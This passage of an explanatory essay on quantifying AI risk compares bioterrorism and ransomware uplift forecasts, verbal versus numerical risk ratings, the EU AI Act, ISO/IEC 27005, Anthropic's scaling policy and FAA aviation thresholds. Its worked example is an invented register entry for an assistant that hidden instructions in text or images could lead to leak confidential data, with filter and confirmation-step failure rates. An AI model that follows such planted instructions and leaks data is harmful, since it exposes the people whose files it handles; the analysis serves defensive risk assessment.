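The participants also misjudged how soon AI would reach the virologists' level. Most expected this only after 2030, although tests had already shown a model doing it. This error is a reason for caution about their forecasts on harder questions. It doesn't mean that the risk was already 1.5%, because that forecast assumed other abilities as well.

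*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a simple model, based on past cases and expert estimates, of the yearly probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. It assumes that AI would help to plan attacks and would raise by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. The probability might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which Righetti equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. Dividing those deaths by the increase in probability implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, an assumption that readers can question separately from the probabilities.

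Righetti's increase is nearly sevenfold and FRI's is fivefold. The similarity is only mildly reassuring, because the two estimates cover different events and assume different abilities, and both rely on expert judgement.

### What a median hides

Half of FRI's experts could have given a baseline far below 0.3% and the other half one far above it, and the median would be the same. It also doesn't show how much the typical expert thinks AI would change the risk. The following forecasts are invented to match FRI's two medians:

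| | Baseline | With more capable AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.01% | 0.01% | None |
| Expert B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2-fold |
| Expert C | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5-fold |
| Expert D | 1% | 2% | 2-fold |
| Expert E | 5% | 20% | 4-fold |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 2-fold |
| Mean | 1.3% | 4.7% | – |

The medians of the forecasts differ by a factor of five, but the median expert expects the risk only to double. Both figures are correct, since the first compares the medians of two sets of forecasts and the second is the median of the increases that individual experts expect. The means are about three to four times as high as the medians, mostly because of Expert E. The mean is more useful to a government that wants to guard against the possibility that Expert E is right, and the median to one that suspects Expert E misunderstood the question.

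A before-and-after claim should therefore report the two medians, the spread of forecasts, and how each expert's forecast changed. A risk register normally has no room for the spread or the individual changes, but it could link to a separate record that includes them.

### Orders of magnitude instead of points

When experts differ by a factor of ten, it may be more honest to ask them only for the right power of ten. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. Probabilistic risk assessment traces the chains of events that could lead to an accident and estimates how likely and how severe each one is. It became prominent in the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core.

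A nuclear engineer can divide a plant into pumps, valves and generators, many with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a modern AI model can't be divided this way, and that it may fail in ways its designers did not anticipate. They therefore ask assessors for broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than exact probabilities. These bands are ranges of probability, unlike the 0–100 scores in NIST's scales.

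According to Murray and colleagues, the framework by Wisakanto and colleagues has ten levels and multiplies three probabilities: that the AI has a dangerous ability, that someone misuses the ability if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm.

Bands this wide hide small disagreements that nobody could settle. Two assessors who put a risk at 0.2% and 0.6% would both choose a band from 0.1% to 1%, although close estimates on either side of a boundary would still fall in different bands.

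Large disagreements stay visible, and the three factors help to explain them. Suppose that two assessors agree on a 50% chance that the ability exists and a 10% chance that someone misuses it. One gives a 1% chance that the misuse causes harm and the other gives 20%, so their totals are 0.05% and 1%. They only need to discuss why misuse would fail to cause harm. If they had written LOW and MODERATE instead, they might not have discovered that they disagreed about only one factor. Wisakanto and colleagues also require assessors to write down their evidence and assumptions, so the two can begin by comparing those.

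### Guesses with decimals

A sceptic could say that all these numbers are guesses made to look precise. The $102 million looks carefully calculated, but one of its four factors is a compromise between 150, 350 and 400. The links between benchmarks and harm are weaker still. The cyber models use Cybench to estimate the size of ransom payments because some of its tasks involve cryptography, and stronger encryption might help a criminal negotiate. Murray and colleagues concede that the size of a ransom may have little to do with either benchmark.

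A range can show how little the estimators know, but only if it is wide enough, and the ranges in these models leave out two kinds of uncertainty. First, the calculation leaves out routes of attack that aren't in the model. Second, the experts give a range for the average damage, which is hard to judge when rare disasters make up much of it. If one successful attack in 1,000 cost $800 million instead of $0.8 million, the average cost per attack would double. With 128 successful attacks a year, as in the ransomware baseline, about seven years out of eight would pass without such a disaster, so experts who judged by recent experience would probably miss it. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these extreme cases separately.

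The second reply is that other people can check the parts of an estimate, even when they can't check the total. To test this, Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, after secretly changing three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was only one expert, and the false values could have been much easier to spot than honest mistakes.

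The ransomware model also passes a rough check against real payments, which would be impossible with a rating of HIGH. Its figures imply that each group collects about $2.1 million in ransoms a year. For an estimated 3,000 such criminals worldwide, that comes to about $600 million, compared with a reported $813 million in actual ransom payments in 2024. The check isn't fully independent, since the number of criminals is an estimate, but a result of $6 million or $60 billion would have exposed a serious error.

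The third reply is that ratings in words depend on the same guesses as probabilities. If the invented team rates the chance of a leak as 1, it must believe something about how many attacks arrive and how often the controls fail. Writing those beliefs down showed that the rating of 1 depended on ignoring the uncertainty about them, and didn't make them any less reliable.

This reply is convincing when a rating is used to claim that a risk is below some limit, because that claim already implies a number. It is weaker when a team only wants to say which of two risks is worse. People can often judge that without a probability for either, and asking for one may only add noise. The reply also doesn't show that anyone must produce a number they have no basis for.

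The decimals are easy to remove, because "about $100 million a year, and possibly two or three times more or less" conveys nearly everything the ransomware estimate can support.

### Checks against what happens

None of these estimates has yet been validated against outcomes. Murray and colleagues asked experts because, they state, no objectively verifiable data connect a benchmark score to a change in real attacks. They compared simulated experts with human ones, but both groups could be far from the truth, a limitation they acknowledge for comparisons among the human experts.

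US aviation regulators require that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support such a figure with long records of how parts fail, but AI has no such records.

Predictions about cyberattacks are probably the easiest to start checking, because attacks are common. The ransomware baseline implies 128 successful attacks a year, so a threefold increase should be obvious within a year if someone counts them. Murray and colleagues report that one of their models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and they expect security firms to be able to detect it. They also want to publish predictions before controlled experiments in which some people do hacking tasks with AI and others without it.

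Even a correct prediction about attacks would leave their cause uncertain. AI improves while criminals, defenders and the police all change what they do, so a rise in ransomware could have several explanations. The effect of safeguards is even harder to isolate, because attackers blocked by one model can switch to another.

Waiting for outcomes barely helps to test estimates of epidemic risk. The chance of ten years without a human-caused epidemic of the size that FRI defined is 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year, and 86% if it is 1.5%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would be only 53% confident in the lower one after ten years without such an epidemic.

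## When is a rating in words enough to accept a risk?

Organisations can't wait decades to find out whether a risk estimate was right, so someone has to accept or reject each risk on the evidence available now. That person compares the residual risk with an acceptance threshold, the level above which the organisation says it will not proceed.

In the invented company, a department head may accept a green risk, only an executive may accept an amber one, and nobody may accept a red one. The prompt injection entry has a total of 4, which is green, so the head of IT can accept it. The rule is clear because the team wrote down its bands. For a loss of $1 million to $10 million, a department head can accept a yearly chance below 1%.

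Without the bands, the rule would be circular. The head of IT could accept the risk because it was rated LOW, and LOW would mean only that the head of IT could accept it. A team that wanted to launch the assistant could get approval just by rating the risk LOW.

### What the rules ask for

The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the EU AI Act's legal rule on residual risk for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can voluntarily follow the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the Act. ISO/IEC 27005 is an international standard with guidance on information security risks. The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's framework for its own catastrophic risks, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026.

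| Rules | Can the rating be in words? | Must it include a probability? | What to compare the risk with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Yes | No, although tests need "probabilistic thresholds" | "Acceptable", which the article doesn't define |
| Code of practice | Yes | Yes, but a word such as "unlikely" is enough | Measurable tiers that the developer defines, with a safety margin |
| ISO/IEC 27005 | Yes | No | Criteria that the organisation sets |
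| Anthropic's policy | Yes | No | Benefits and, in some cases, the risk from competitors' models |

Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the system's overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify who judges this or by what standard. It does require a company to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls where it can't eliminate a risk, and give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system.

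The article mentions numbers only in its rule on testing, which requires companies to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined in advance. One such threshold would be "at most 1% of test attacks succeed". But a system that passes this test can still be more likely than not to leak data in a year with 100 attempts, so passing doesn't show that the residual risk is acceptable.

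One proposal for interpreting the Act, *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, links acceptable residual risk to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a principle from safety regulation. Under ALARP, a company keeps adding safety measures until the next one would cost far more than the improvement is worth. Comparing cost with benefit also works better with numbers. In the invented company, instructions hidden in images can get past both controls. The company couldn't work out from the words "amber" and "green" whether a $30,000 image scanner is worth buying. At the success rates assumed earlier, it is, because closing that gap would reduce the expected loss by nearly $60,000 a year.

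### The code of practice and its safety margin

The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter assumed its obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. These companies must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The code's examples of a suitable format include a single word ("moderate" or "critical"), a pair of words ("unlikely" and "high"), and a pair of ranges, one in percentages and one in euros.

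The code is stricter about acceptance criteria than about risk estimates. For each of the main risks, a company must define tiers that it can measure, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the next step as comparing the risk estimates with these criteria. However, the code requires companies to define the tiers by what a model can do, and including risk estimates in the definitions is optional. A company could therefore measure its model's abilities precisely and still describe the likelihood of harm in one word.

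The company must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that someone gets around its safeguards or switches them off. This is hard on an ordinal scale, which ranks levels without measuring the distances between them. If the invented company required its estimate to be at most a third of its 1% threshold, or about 0.33%, the team's best guess of 0.8% would fail, although its rating would still be LOW. A company that rates risks only in words could require them to be a whole level below the threshold, but it wouldn't know how large that margin was.

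Numerical margins have problems too. Anthropic's original policy required a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and its thresholds for dangerous abilities. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates because it thought the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the necessary buffer precisely.

Two of the code's reporting requirements would improve almost any risk register. First, the company must compare the risk with its safeguards in place to the risk from the "fully elicited" model, meaning a model after testers have drawn out as much of its ability as they can. This is much like comparing ratings after and before controls. Second, the company must list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

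### ISO/IEC 27005

ISO/IEC 27005, last revised in 2022, lets an organisation rate risks in words, scores or probabilities. The organisation should set its acceptance criteria in advance, and it can authorise different levels of management to accept different levels of risk. The owner of a risk then approves the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk. The invented company's rule for green, amber and red risks would fit this guidance, with or without its written bands.

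### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's policy requires an argument about risk but not a measurement of it. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, it must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its mitigations. It must also assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits of its models justify that risk.

In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But the policy doesn't call for numbers, and in its August report Anthropic stated its main claims in words such as "very unlikely". This makes the comparison with benefits hard to check, because a "low" risk and a large benefit have no common unit.

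The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each report and decide whether to proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board, normally hear about the decision afterwards. But they must approve the report if marginal risk, the risk that Anthropic's own models add, plays a major role in the decision.

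An outside review is required only if a report covers a model past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The trust can request a review at any other time.

Earlier versions of the policy made a firmer commitment. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that the first version listed the mitigations needed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put them in place in time.

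In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the company's commitment to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" for safety, for example that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It accepts that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and thinks third parties should ultimately judge the arguments.

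### How aviation gives words a number

Aircraft certification also uses ratings in words, but each word has a number. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in its advisory circular AC 25.1309 how manufacturers can show that a failure is rare enough for the harm it would cause. The figures are approximate:

| Effect of the failure | Highest likelihood allowed | Average probability per flight hour |
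|---|---|---|
| Minor | Probable | More than 1 in 100,000 |
| Major | Remote | 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion or less |

The last figure comes from accident records. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one per billion flight hours for each.

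The threshold for a single failure therefore follows from a limit on the total. The invented company's 1% threshold has no such basis. With forty risks at that threshold, the yearly chance of a serious event can reach about one in three, which nobody decided was acceptable.

Testing alone can't show that a failure happens less than once per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, manufacturers would need about 3 billion flight hours without the failure to be 95% confident of that. One aircraft flying non-stop would take more than 340,000 years to log those hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years, and a major design change would restart the count.

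Manufacturers instead calculate the figure from higher failure rates that they can measure. Suppose an aircraft has three separate control systems, each failing about once in 1,000 hours, and only the loss of all three is catastrophic. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is about one in a billion (1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000). Engineers can measure a rate of one in 1,000 with a few tens of thousands of hours of testing, or take it from the service records of similar parts.

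This calculation depends heavily on the systems failing independently. If 1% of each system's failures had a cause that disabled all three at once, the chance of losing all three would be about one in 100,000 per hour, 10,000 times the calculated figure. FAA rules therefore don't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable it is.

AI developers don't have the service records or the independent parts with known failure rates. The FAA doesn't apply these probabilities to software errors. Software doesn't wear out at a steady rate as parts do, so manufacturers have to follow a strict development process instead. Harmful behaviour by an AI model is more like a programming mistake than a worn part, so requiring an AI developer to demonstrate a one-in-a-billion risk would go beyond what the FAA requires for ordinary aircraft software.

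AI developers could more easily copy the FAA's practice of matching the depth of analysis to the severity of the failure. Engineers can often assess less serious failures by reasoned judgement alone, while catastrophic ones normally need a calculation as well.

### Decisions that need only a word

A word is enough if every reasonable reading of it would lead to the same decision. The invented register also gives a LOW rating to the risk that the assistant sends a harmless notice to the wrong team. Even at the highest values in its bands, a 50% yearly chance and a $10,000 loss, the expected loss is only $5,000 a year. An executive can accept this risk without asking what LOW means, because that loss is far below any threshold the company would care about.

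Ratings in words are also enough for sorting a long list of risks. If a team has 200 risks and time to study 20, it can use rough ratings to choose which 20. Some of its choices will be wrong, but it can correct them at the next review, as long as nobody treats the other 180 risks as accepted.

A rating in words is also enough when a decision risks little and is easy to reverse. Suppose five employees try the assistant for a month on files that contain nothing confidential. A "low" rating is enough to start, because little can go wrong and the company can stop the trial at any time. The harm has to be reversible too. If an assistant leaks customer records, switching it off won't get them back.

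### Decisions that need more

A rating of LOW is not enough to accept the prompt injection risk once the assistant handles confidential files, because readers who interpret it differently might disagree about whether to launch. On the register's own scale, the expected loss is under $100,000 a year. But a reader who takes LOW to mean a 20% chance, which US intelligence agencies would still call "very unlikely", would put the expected loss at up to $2 million a year.

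Releasing a powerful AI model can affect millions of people who had no say in the decision. Under the code of practice, a developer may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it hasn't, the European Commission lists restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model among the possible responses. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. It therefore needs better evidence before releasing a downloadable model.

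Small differences in probability matter when the harm is severe. An assessor could reasonably call either a 0.1% or a 0.01% yearly chance "very low", but for an event that would cost $100 billion, the two chances differ by $90 million a year in expected loss.

A risk can also rise a lot and keep the same rating in words. To track the change from one report to the next, a reader would need a probability, a ratio such as "about twice as high as in February", or at least the main factors that changed.

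A developer with no sound basis for a probability could use other measurable thresholds. For example, it could require stronger safeguards before releasing a model that solves a certain share of laboratory problems. This threshold is easier to check than a yearly chance of catastrophe, and the developer doesn't have to invent a probability. But it doesn't show how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place.

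Defining such a threshold can be hard too. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is roughly a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### The invented entry as a checkable statement

The original entry has a total of 4, the word LOW and a line about 300 clean tests. The version below uses the figures assumed in earlier sections and includes what a reader needs to check the rating.

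| Field | Rewritten entry |
|---|---|
| Event | An outsider's hidden instructions make the assistant leak confidential data, at a cost of $1 million to $10 million |
| Period | The next 12 months |
| Attempts | About 100 |
| Baseline | A 20–50% chance of at least one leak, with the spam filter and the model's own training but without the two new controls |
| Control coverage | The filter scans text but not images, and the confirmation step covers messages but not web links. About 5% of attempts may avoid both |
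| Probability with controls | 2–20%, with an average of about 4% |
| Evidence | 300 test attacks in text, none successful; the team's estimates for each step of an attack |
| Confidence | Low, because the team has no incident records and hasn't tested the image route |
| Acceptance threshold | Under 1% for a department head |
| Rating and decision | Likelihood 2, impact 4, total 8 (amber). The head of IT can't accept it |
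| Reopen if | Any leak occurs, a test attack succeeds, the filter misses a daily test, the confirmation step stops a real leak, more than 20 attempts arrive in a month, or the company changes the model or either control |

The probability comes from the 27 combinations of high, middle and low estimates used earlier, plus the 5% of attempts that avoid both controls and succeed 0.4% of the time. Those attempts alone give a 2% yearly chance of a leak, so the risk would stay above the threshold even if the controls stopped every other attempt.

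A stopped leak is one of the reopening conditions because one in the first year may mean that the filter or the assistant is weaker than the team thought. The team estimates that 4% of hidden instructions get past the filter and that the assistant follows 2% of those. With 100 attempts a year, the confirmation step should therefore stop a leak only about once in 14 years.

An executive could accept the amber risk for two months while the team closes the gap. The chance of a leak in that time is about 0.7%. This doesn't make the risk LOW, because the threshold applies to a full year, and any risk looks small over a short enough period. The executive should therefore set an end date and not renew the acceptance automatically.

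### Evidence that would support LOW

The 300 clean tests by themselves don't support a rating of LOW, since they are compatible with a yearly chance of a leak as high as 63%. None of them used the image route, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't cover it.

The team should first make the filter scan images, or stop the assistant from opening web links by itself, and then test that the change works. Closing the gap completely would bring the best guess back to 0.8% a year. But the average over the 27 combinations would still be 2.3%, because the team is so unsure about each step. The team would therefore also need better evidence about the steps.

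About 30,000 complete attacks without a leak would be enough, but the team probably wouldn't get that result even if its best guess of 0.008% per attempt were correct. At that rate, it should expect two or three leaks in 30,000 attacks, and the chance of none is only 9%.

Like an aircraft manufacturer, the team could instead measure the steps separately, because each one fails often enough to count:

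| What the team tests | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the filter misses hidden instructions | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Whether the assistant follows instructions that reach it | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Whether data get past the confirmation step | 300 | 30 | 10% |

Multiplying the three rates gives 0.008% per attempt. The approximate 95% upper limit is 0.0136%, or just over 1.3% a year, which is still too high for LOW. With ten times as many tests (23,000 tests of single steps) and the same failure rates, the limit would fall to about 0.94% a year, which would support the rating. A few failures more or less would then hardly change the result.

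The calculation is valid only if the steps fail independently. The team can partly check this by giving the assistant the 40 attacks that got past the filter. If the assistant follows about 2% of attacks whether or not they got past the filter, it should follow none or one of the 40. If it follows five, the same attacks probably get past both layers, and the real risk is higher than the product of the three rates.

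These tests also have to resemble real attacks, and the team would have to repeat them when attackers improve or the company replaces the model. Shared incident records, like the 2,000 company-years in the earlier example, would support a yearly chance of under 1% without any assumption about how realistic the tests were.
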